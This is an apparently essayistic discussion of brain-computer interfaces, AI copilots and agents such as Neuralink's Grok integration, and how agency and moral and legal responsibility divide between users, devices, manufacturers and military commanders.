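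People can also act for a long time without knowing it. In a method called facilitated communication, a helper supports the hand of a disabled person who appears to type messages. In controlled tests in the 1990s, researchers showed the helper and the disabled person different pictures, and the typed answers named what the helper had seen. The helpers were writing the messages themselves but believed that the disabled person was writing them.

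The feeling of having caused a movement may depend partly on the state of the brain beforehand. Mehta describes a 2025 study by Tommaso Bertoni and colleagues, who found that the timing of a slow rhythm in the brain's movement areas, up to half a second before a movement, predicted how strongly people felt they had caused it.

In interviews for *What is it like to use a BCI?*, users of brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) tended to feel that they had caused the output when the device did what they had in mind. They also thought of the device as a tool that could have done nothing without them. "I can make a machine do it," said one user, Nicole. According to *Understanding Technology, Changing the World* (2021), a German survey found strong support for counting actions through a BCI as human actions, but users themselves tended to disown the ones that went wrong.

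An AI system that predicts well what people want will often do what its user has in mind. If this match between intention and action is enough to make her feel that she acted, she may feel that way even when the system would have done the same without her.

### Sharing the controls

In shared control, a person's signal and a program's own decisions together determine what a device does. Johannes Lee and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested this in 2025 with AI "copilots", programs that infer what the user is probably trying to do and help her do it. Three healthy people and one person with paralysis used scalp electrodes to move a cursor to targets and to move blocks with a robotic arm. With a copilot, the participant with paralysis hit targets at 3.9 times the rate without one, and could complete the block task only with a copilot.

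A copilot helps a lot when the signals are weak ones from the scalp, but it might improve a good implant much less. Still, the machine's help let this participant move blocks they could not move alone, and it would be strange to say that they did less by succeeding with help than by failing without it.

The difficulty comes when the person and the copilot disagree. A simple way to combine them is to take a weighted average. Let u be the velocity decoded from the person's brain, a the velocity the copilot prefers, and α the copilot's share of control, from 0 to 1. The cursor then moves at

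v = (1 − α)u + αa

Suppose that she wants to go left at full speed (u = −1) and the copilot predicts that she wants to go right (a = 1), so that v = 2α − 1. With α at 0.3, the cursor goes left at 40% of full speed. With α at 0.7, it goes right at the same speed, and however hard she concentrates, she can't turn it round unless the copilot changes its prediction. When her command and the prediction match, α has no effect on the cursor, so she could use the device for weeks without learning which of the two determines its direction when they differ.

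A copilot also has to assume that she wants one of the things it recognises. This works well in an experiment with marked targets, but would work badly for someone who wanted to leave the cursor in an empty part of the screen.

When an implant produces speech, the copilot may contribute some of the words. Maslen and Rainey (2020), in *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*, discuss how the user's control is affected when machine learning and language models help decode the words she imagines saying. She is unlikely to care which route a robotic arm took to bring her the right cup, but a device that improves the wording of her apology has changed part of what she was trying to do.

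Brad Smith, the Neuralink user whom Grok helps with replies, wrote on X that he was "typing this straight from my brain". Futurism notes that the message contained several em-dashes, which chatbots use a lot, but many people use them too, so they don't prove that Grok wrote it. t3n's *Neuralink-Patient enthüllt* reports that Grok drafted some of the answers he posted. The neurologist Eran Klein describes this kind of help as a trade-off between speed and accuracy. In Klein's sense, a draft is inaccurate if it isn't what Smith would have said, even if it is grammatical and true.

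### Ordering dinner in five steps

An agent takes over much more than a copilot, as when the man with ALS silently says "Hey, Neuralink" and leaves a task to Grok. During tests of the prototype, he also phoned his wife. The system turned his brain signals into synthetic speech and fed it straight into the call, according to Chip.pl. According to *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли*, users can also order food through the phone connection, and the system can begin a call with an automatic greeting explaining why the caller's voice is synthetic.

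Suppose he wants something hot to eat. The steps are wanting a meal, asking the machine for it, planning how to find a restaurant, choosing a dish, and placing the order. The table shows who would decide each step with three kinds of system. The last column describes a generic agent because Neuralink hasn't published details of how Grok handles such a task.

| Step | Plain cursor | Cursor with a copilot | Agent |
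|---|---|---|---|
| Wish: something hot to eat | He does | He does | He does |
| Request: what he tells the machine to do | He does, one click at a time | He does, one click at a time | He does, if the decoder gets the words right |
| Plan: which website and restaurant to try | He does | He does | The agent does |
| Choice: which dish to order | He does | He does, though the copilot may pull him towards another button | The agent does, unless he named a dish or it asks him |
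| Execution: filling in the order and paying | He does, through the decoder | He and the copilot do | The agent does |

With a plain cursor, he may need thirty clicks, and some will go wrong, but he sees each mistake and can correct it. With an agent, he makes one request, and a mistake in it affects everything that follows. At the 5.8% error rate of Neuralink's speech decoder, and if errors were independent, the chance of getting all eight words of "Hey Neuralink, order me some soup for tonight" right would be

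0.942⁸ ≈ 0.62

so more than a third of such requests would contain a mistake. Many of these would do no harm, but he would not want the agent to order soap. It could show him the decoded request and wait for a "yes" before starting, which would cost him a second or two.

The system must also recognise when he is making a request. Software now detects this, so he no longer has to press a button. That helps someone who is losing the use of his muscles, but it also removes a separate command that he had to give on purpose. The phrase "Hey, Neuralink" partly replaces that command. It is a practical substitute for the "I" factor, since he is unlikely to think those words just because he is hungry, though he might if he were remembering yesterday's order.

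Once the agent starts, it is natural to say that he ordered dinner, just as if he had asked his wife to ring the restaurant. But it doesn't follow that he did everything involved. Philosophers since Elizabeth Anscombe have held that an act can be intentional under one description but not another. In Mehta's example, a man flips a switch to turn on a light, and the heating comes on instead. He intentionally flipped the switch but didn't intentionally turn on the heating. Similarly, the man with the implant may have intentionally ordered soup without intentionally ordering lentil soup from the most expensive restaurant in town.

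Steinert and colleagues' distinction between kinds of control leads to a similar conclusion. The man started the order, so it counts as his action. While the agent compares restaurants, he may have only a veto, and by their test the individual choices aren't his actions. An advocate of agents might compare the order to a drive from Paris to Rome, which is the driver's action even though she changes gear hundreds of times without thinking. But her gear changes come from habits she acquired by driving, whereas the agent's choices come from a company's training.

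The user can take back some of the choice by asking for lentil soup without bread from the café on the corner. Or the agent can offer him three soups and let him pick, though the agent still chooses which three he sees. That is usually good enough for dinner. But the same agent might one day show him a medical form and wait for a "yes" or "no", and Glannon doubts that such simple answers through a BCI can express the values behind a decision about life-sustaining treatment.

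Getting the right dinner doesn't prove that he chose it. Suppose he asks for rice, the decoder produces "ice", and the agent orders rice anyway because he has it every Tuesday. He gets what he intended and probably feels that he ordered it. But if the agent would have ordered rice whatever he said, his request made no difference, and his intention didn't cause the result in the right way. He could test this by asking for noodles one Tuesday and seeing whether the agent still orders rice.

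## Who is responsible for what is done through an implant?

A person can be responsible for something that wasn't her action. If a man parks on a hill, forgets the handbrake and the car rolls into his neighbour's fence, he has to answer for the damage even though he wasn't driving. In the same way, the user of an implant may have to answer for a movement that she neither started nor steered. Moral and legal responsibility can also differ. Someone is morally responsible for a harm if it is fair to blame them for it, and legally liable if a court can punish them or make them pay. A company, for example, may have to pay for an accident that was nobody's fault.

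### What responsibility requires

Most philosophers think people are morally responsible for what they do only if they have enough control over it, know enough about what they are doing, and can respond to reasons. A driver who would have braked for a child can respond to reasons, unlike a sleepwalker. The American philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza think a person has enough control over an act if it comes from a process that is her own and that responds to reasons.

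*An Anticipatory Approach to Ethico-Legal Implications of Future Neurotechnology* contrasts Fischer and Ravizza's standard case with the hybrid control that a person has through a neural device. With an implant, the process that produces the movement includes a decoder, which responds to brain signals, not to reasons. When a woman reaching for a cup with a robotic arm sees that the cup is steaming, the decoder will stop the arm only if noticing the steam changes her brain signals in a way it can detect.

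Implants can also give people more responsibility. A man who can't communicate isn't to blame for failing to warn a visitor about a loose stair, but once he has a speech decoder he can be at fault for keeping quiet. A driver who has her first seizure at the wheel has done nothing wrong, but driving would have been reckless if an implant like Rita Leggett's had shown her a red warning light before she set off. Brain stimulation might help a severely depressed person respond to reasons again, but it might also make a supervisor too cheerful to take a warning seriously.

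An augmented person who can foresee more may therefore owe other people more care. *Applying the Brain-Computer Interface Discourse to Negligence* argues that courts should examine how control of the device works, what harm to others was reasonably foreseeable, and what precautions the user could have taken. The American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known formula for this in 1947. Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Someone who leaves out the precaution is negligent if

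B < PL

Suppose a fault at a power station would do £1 million of damage. An ordinary supervisor has reason to think there is a 1% chance of a fault tonight, so she should take any precaution that costs less than £10,000. An augmented supervisor can see from the sensors that the chance is 20%, so she should be willing to spend up to £200,000 on precautions.

But the augmented supervisor would have time to consider only a few of the sensor readings she could call up. After an accident, investigators would know which reading had mattered and might blame her for missing it. A sensible supervisor might then refuse the implant. Courts could reduce this problem by judging her against other competent people with the same implant, rather than against everything she could have looked up. They similarly judge a surgeon by the standards of surgeons.

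### The driver and the dog owner

*Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces* (Burwell, Sample and Racine, 2017) reviews 42 articles and finds a basic disagreement. Some writers think brain-computer interfaces are much like other technologies and need only small changes to the law. Others think existing ideas of responsibility are inadequate for them.

Writers in the first group often compare the user to a driver, who is responsible for what her car does, or to a parent or dog owner. The driver is a good comparison for someone moving a cursor, since she steers, but the dog owner is a better one for someone with a copilot or an AI agent. The owner doesn't choose each of the dog's movements, but he chose to keep it, knows its temper and can put it on a lead.

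Burwell and colleagues also report objections to this view. A passing thought might set off a BCI, whereas a driver can imagine a turn without turning the wheel. Somebody might also hack the device.

The comparisons also depend on the assumption that the user could have done without the machine. A dog owner can leave an unreliable dog at home, but a man who speaks only through an implant would lose his voice if he stopped using it, so it seems unfair to treat his speech as a risk he could easily have avoided.

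### When the maker answers

Another proposal is to treat unintended movements as faults in the device and make the manufacturer pay. Erler and Müller want manufacturers to be liable when a device malfunctions and the user clearly bears no responsibility. Manufacturers can test thousands of devices and spread the cost of accidents over all their customers, which a single user can't do.

It is hard to say what counts as a malfunction, though. A decoder will sometimes guess wrong even when it works as its designers promised. It also depends on its user's signals, which may be worse when she is tired or has skipped her calibration. The injured person would usually have to prove that the device was defective, but the manufacturer has most of the evidence.

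The European Union has made this easier for products sold from 9 December 2026. Its new product liability rules cover software and let a court presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The rules don't help if the manufacturer has gone bankrupt, as makers of implants sometimes do.

More than one company or professional may also bear responsibility. For deep brain stimulation, *Emergent Neurotechnologies and Challenges to Responsibility Frameworks* (2021) lists the engineers who designed the device, its manufacturer, the surgeon who implanted it and the neurologist who chose its settings. A manufacturer could fairly object to paying for harm caused by a setting it had warned the neurologist not to use.

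### Responsibility by degrees

Schönau (2021), in *The Spectrum of Responsibility Ascription for End Users of Neurotechnologies*, decides between the user and the maker case by case, based on how a device makes control possible and how far the user can exercise it. The more a person can act intentionally through the device, the more responsible she is for the result. If a malfunction takes control away from her, she gradually loses responsibility too.

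This fits the variety of implants much better than a single rule. But a person's control at the time isn't all that matters. A drunk driver may have very little control when he hits a cyclist, but we still blame him because he gave up that control by drinking. Similarly, a user could reduce her control by giving her copilot a larger share. If responsibility depended only on control, she would be less to blame for whatever happened next, and people who wanted to avoid blame would have a reason to let their machines do more. Schönau's scale therefore has to consider how the user came to have so little control.

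Degrees of blame also don't determine how a court should divide the compensation owed. If the user had 30% of the control over an arm that injured someone, it doesn't follow that she should collect 30% of her compensation from him.

### Three grounds for holding the user liable

In 2018, the legal scholar Christoph Bublitz and his colleagues applied mainly European civil law to BCIs. As Livanis and colleagues summarise their argument, a user can be liable for harmful actions she performs with a BCI, for failing to prevent harm that results from using it, and for foreseeable harm from using it at all.

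Bublitz and colleagues concluded that general principles of law can deal with most cases. According to a summary by INTERFACES, the research project that produced the paper, the user will usually be responsible even if a self-learning computer was controlling the harmful event. She can be negligent without having foreseen the particular accident, because it is enough that she used a machine that "may foreseeably produce unforeseeable consequences". In claims for compensation, they favour strict liability, under which she pays even if she took every reasonable care.

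Criminal law normally requires a guilty act as well as a guilty mind, and lawyers have usually understood the act as a bodily movement. A completely paralysed person makes no such movement when he uses a brain-computer interface. It would be odd if this let him commit fraud through a computer with impunity, so courts would probably have to count using the device as the act.

A user can be at fault for failing to prevent harm only if she had time to prevent it. The last ground, foreseeable harm from putting the device to use, may cover too much, because almost any adaptive machine will foreseeably do something unexpected someday. It also treats disabled people harshly. A healthy man who knocks over a vase pays if he was careless, but under strict liability a man with a robotic arm would pay even if he was careful. Taking into account the United Nations convention on the rights of disabled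 people, Bublitz and colleagues suggest reconsidering liability for negligence when a device restores a lost ability. Someone who bought a headset for games would have less claim to leniency.

Livanis and colleagues also mention Davidoff's doubt about whether users should answer for actions that don't reflect their full state of mind, since a BCI records only a small part of the brain's activity. But responsibility depends on whether the device recorded the right part of that activity, not on how much it recorded. A signature on a contract reflects very little of what the signer was thinking, and we still hold her to it.

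If users are responsible for harm they do to others through a BCI, they may also have a claim to make serious decisions about themselves through one. *Brain–Computer Interfaces, Completely Locked-In State in Neurodegenerative Diseases, and End-of-Life Decisions* argues that, for consistency, these decisions would include assisted suicide where the law allows it. The argument has some force, but the two cases call for different standards of proof. A civil court can order someone to pay for a vase if he probably broke it on purpose, but a decoder reading that is only probably correct isn't enough to justify helping a person die.

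### What the public and the users think

Schmid, Friedrich and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people in Germany aged 18 to 65 in the summer of 2018 (*Thoughts Unlocked by Technology*, 2021). The respondents watched a two-minute video in which a paralysed person used a BCI to move a robotic arm and a woman used one to fly a simple drone. They then rated statements on a seven-point scale.

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
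|---|---|---|---|
| The user is responsible for actions through a BCI | 76.1% | 18.1% | 5.8% |
| An action through a BCI is still a human action | 69.1% | 22.6% | 8.3% |
| The law should regulate the use of BCIs | 56.3% | 25.8% | 17.9% |
| People should need a licence to use a BCI | 44.6% | 26.7% | 28.7% |

At least 7% of the respondents must have held the user responsible without agreeing that the action was a human one. That position is consistent. If a man forgets his handbrake and his car rolls away, we can blame him even though the car's rolling is not a human action.

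The survey is less informative about accidents. Its video explained that BCIs take effort and training, but showed people controlling them deliberately and successfully. Schmid and colleagues acknowledge that the video may have made respondents more favourable, and that they can't say whether opinions would differ for a passive device. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had tried a BCI.

Two of the researchers had earlier interviewed 24 healthy people with experience of BCIs, including gamers, developers and people who had steered a flight simulator. These users tended to deny responsibility, at least for actions that failed or did harm. Some may have been making excuses, as drivers do when they blame the car for a skid. But they also knew from experience how often the devices make mistakes.

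Femke Nijboer and colleagues put similar questions to 145 BCI researchers who had attended a conference in California in 2010. Burwell and colleagues report that a majority held users responsible for the actions and messages they produced with a BCI. Researchers understand the devices better than the public does, but they also have an interest in the answer, because they might be held responsible if users are not.

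### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn would cause harms for which nobody could fairly be held responsible. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she can predict and control its behaviour well enough. The makers of an ordinary machine can, because they decide how it will behave. A machine that keeps learning changes its own behaviour in use, so in some cases neither its makers nor its operator can predict what it will do. Matthias called the result a responsibility gap.

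Wolkenstein, Jox and Friedrich connect the problem to the algorithms that perform the computer's share of control in a BCI. A decoder that adapts to its user fits Matthias's description fairly well. Unlike a factory robot, it also creates what Bublitz and colleagues call an epistemic gap. After an accident, nobody may be able to tell whether the person or the device started the movement. Somebody may be fully to blame even though we can't find out who.

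Grübler (2011), in *Beyond the responsibility gap*, thinks the argument is less plausible than it looks, because people can be responsible for an act, even a simple one, without causal control of every detail. A man who throws a snowball at a window doesn't control the air currents, but he is still responsible for breaking the window. In the same way, a user can be responsible for an act even though an engineer who follows the signals from outside will find many steps that the user didn't control. Grübler is right about details like these, but his reply helps less when the whole result differs from anything the user was trying to do.

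Matthias's gap is also narrower than it first appears. A company that can't predict its machine's behaviour usually knows this and decides to sell the machine anyway. If that decision was reckless, someone is to blame. If it was reasonable, some harms will still be nobody's fault, like the rare harms from a good vaccine. The law can compensate the victims through strict liability or a public fund, which closes the legal gap, but having to pay doesn't make someone blameworthy.

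### Does a person in the loop close the gap?

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control" over an autonomous system. Their proposal gives a reason to doubt that making a person part of every decision, as merging would thoroughly do, solves the problem.

The first condition, which they call tracking, is that the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant human reasons for and against acting, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The second, tracing, is that what the system does must be traceable to at least one person, among those who designed or operate it, who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

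Neither condition requires anybody to approve each act. A car's airbag can meet both even though it inflates without the driver's approval. It inflates in the kind of crash where people want protection, and its engineers understand it and know that they are responsible for it. A supervisor who approves an AI system's plans without understanding them takes part in every decision but may meet neither condition. The developers who clicked "approve" on more and more code without writing a comment may have been close to that position.

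An implant could help with tracking if it let a machine respond sooner to its user's reasons. But the machine might also respond to passing thoughts, which aren't her reasons for doing anything. The implant does little for tracing, because a faster link doesn't help her understand the system.

The American anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the supervisor's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator can absorb the blame for an automated system they hardly controlled, which protects the company that built it.

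In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver behind the wheel had been looking at her phone. They also found that the software had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian, and that Uber switched off the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

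She bore some responsibility, because she could have watched the road. But Uber had given her a job that people do badly, watching a machine that seldom needs help, and had removed a safeguard that didn't depend on her attention. Adding a person to a system closes the responsibility gap only if that person has a realistic chance of preventing the harm. One test is whether a competent person who did everything the job allowed would have prevented it. If not, the person's presence gives the company somebody to blame without protecting the victim.

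### An arm that injures a carer

Suppose a paralysed man called Daniel uses an implant to operate a robotic arm that has a copilot. His carer, Ana, leans over to straighten his pillow, and the arm swings to the right and breaks her wrist. The accident could have happened in three ways.

In the first case, Daniel was annoyed with Ana and pictured pushing her away, and the arm did it. People have hostile thoughts all the time, and he isn't to blame for this one. He might be to blame if the arm had done the same thing the week before and he had neither told anyone nor locked it when she came near. The manufacturer might also be at fault if it could have built a decoder that required an attempted movement or a separate command before moving the arm.

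In the second, Daniel was trying to keep the arm still, and the decoder misread his signals. *Use of Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces in Pediatric Neurosurgery* gives faulty decoding and interference from outside electrical fields as possible causes of such accidents. Cinel, Valeriani and Poli (2019), in *Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation*, ask whether the designer or the user should answer for a wrong command. Daniel seems blameless here. The manufacturer could have predicted that a mistake like this would happen eventually, though not this particular one. If Daniel makes 400 movements a day and one in 20,000 goes dangerously wrong, he can expect a dangerous movement about every 50 days.

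In the third case, Daniel saw the danger and tried to move the arm to the left. The copilot predicted that he wanted the glass on his right, and its share of control was large enough to overrule him. *What will this do to me and my brain?* discusses such shared control. Daniel used his share to try to prevent the injury, so blaming him would be perverse, unless he had turned up the copilot's share after a warning not to. The people to question are those who designed the copilot to overrule him when someone else was nearby, or who set its share so high.

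| Cause | What Daniel was trying to do | What the device's log would show | Who is most likely at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stray thought | Nothing | A command to go right | Nobody, or Daniel or the maker if it had happened before |
| Decoding error | Keep still | A command to go right | The maker, if the error rate was too high for use near people |
| Copilot's correction | Go left | A command to go left, which the copilot overruled | The maker, or whoever set the copilot's share |

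A log of the decoded commands would identify the copilot's correction, which is a good reason to require such a log. But it couldn't distinguish the stray thought from the decoding error, since it would show the same command in both cases. Daniel could say what he had been thinking, but he would have a reason to lie, and he might not be sure himself.

Ana's compensation shouldn't have to wait until somebody settles this. A sensor that slowed the arm near a person, or a limit on its force, would probably have prevented the injury in all three cases. If the manufacturer could have fitted one cheaply and didn't, a court could find it negligent without knowing what happened in Daniel's head. If the arm already had every reasonable safeguard, insurance could pay. Many countries require drivers to have insurance. A health service that provides robotic arms could buy similar insurance for their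 users, so that disabled people don't have to pay extra to move.

### Drones directed by thought

Military researchers have been interested in BCIs for decades. In 2015 the US military's research agency, DARPA, revealed that Jan Scheuermann, a paralysed woman with a brain implant, had flown a simulated F-35 fighter. In 2018 the agency said a person with an implant had directed three simulated aircraft at once. That year it also began a programme called N3 to develop interfaces that healthy soldiers could use without surgery. The next year it funded six research teams and named controlling drone swarms as one possible use.

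*Cyborg Soldier 2050*, a 2019 report for the US Department of Defense, predicted that links between brains and machines would eventually let soldiers communicate directly with autonomous systems and with each other. Erler and Müller cite a 2020 study by the research institute RAND that discusses controlling drone swarms by thought, as well as more ambitious plans to reduce soldiers' pain and regulate their fear. They also report that the American and Chinese armed forces are both considering silent brain-to-brain communication, partly to speed up decisions.

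Competition makes restraint harder. Livanis and colleagues report that a French government security body compared the military uses of neuroscience to the state of nuclear technology in the 1960s. They also cite researchers who doubt that countries will soon agree on common rules for BCIs.

American policy requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under the laws of war, someone has to judge before an attack whether the target is a military one and whether the likely harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. An interface that keeps a soldier connected to every drone does not ensure that the soldier makes these judgments.

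Suppose one soldier directs 50 drones, and each finds a possible target every five minutes. She then has ten decisions a minute, or six seconds for each. If a careful judgement takes 30 seconds and entering the answer by hand takes one, the work needs

10 × 31 ÷ 60 ≈ 5.2 soldiers

An implant that cut the time for entering the answer to 0.3 seconds would reduce the number of soldiers needed to about 5.05, so the army would still need six. If it sent only one, she would have to approve most attacks without judging them, and the implant would mainly help her approve them faster.

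A device could also bypass her judgement by detecting what she recognises before she has thought about it. In 2012 DARPA described tests of a system that showed soldiers images from a camera and used scalp electrodes to detect their brains' response to a possible threat. The software raised 810 false alarms an hour on its own and five with a person, while 2,304 events an hour went past. That is an impressive improvement for a lookout, but it allows only about a second and a half for each event, and the brain response shows only that something stood out. If engineers connected the same signal to a weapon, a soldier might start an attack by noticing a man with a spade, without having decided that it would be lawful to kill him.

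A fast link would be more useful for calling attacks off. If a soldier sees a child run towards a target while the missile is in flight, calling off the attack most of a second sooner might save the child. The soldier would still have to be watching that drone and not one of the other 49.

The plans to regulate fear could weaken a soldier's ability to respond to reasons. Fear can make soldiers shoot too soon, so reducing it might sometimes prevent a crime. But dread or disgust may also make a soldier stop and question an order. If the army's device had dulled that reaction, the officers who ordered its use would share responsibility for what she failed to question.

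Brain-to-brain communication would make it even harder to trace an attack to anyone. *What will this do to me and my brain?* points out that two people would be involved, neither fully aware of their part in the result. For example, a spotter might think he had only passed on a suspicion, while the soldier who received it might mistake it for her own conclusion.

If one of the soldier's 50 drones killed a family, investigators would find her approval in the log. They should also find out who assigned her 50 drones. Commanders can be responsible under the laws of war for crimes they should have prevented, and the officer who made that assignment had much longer to decide than the soldier's six seconds.
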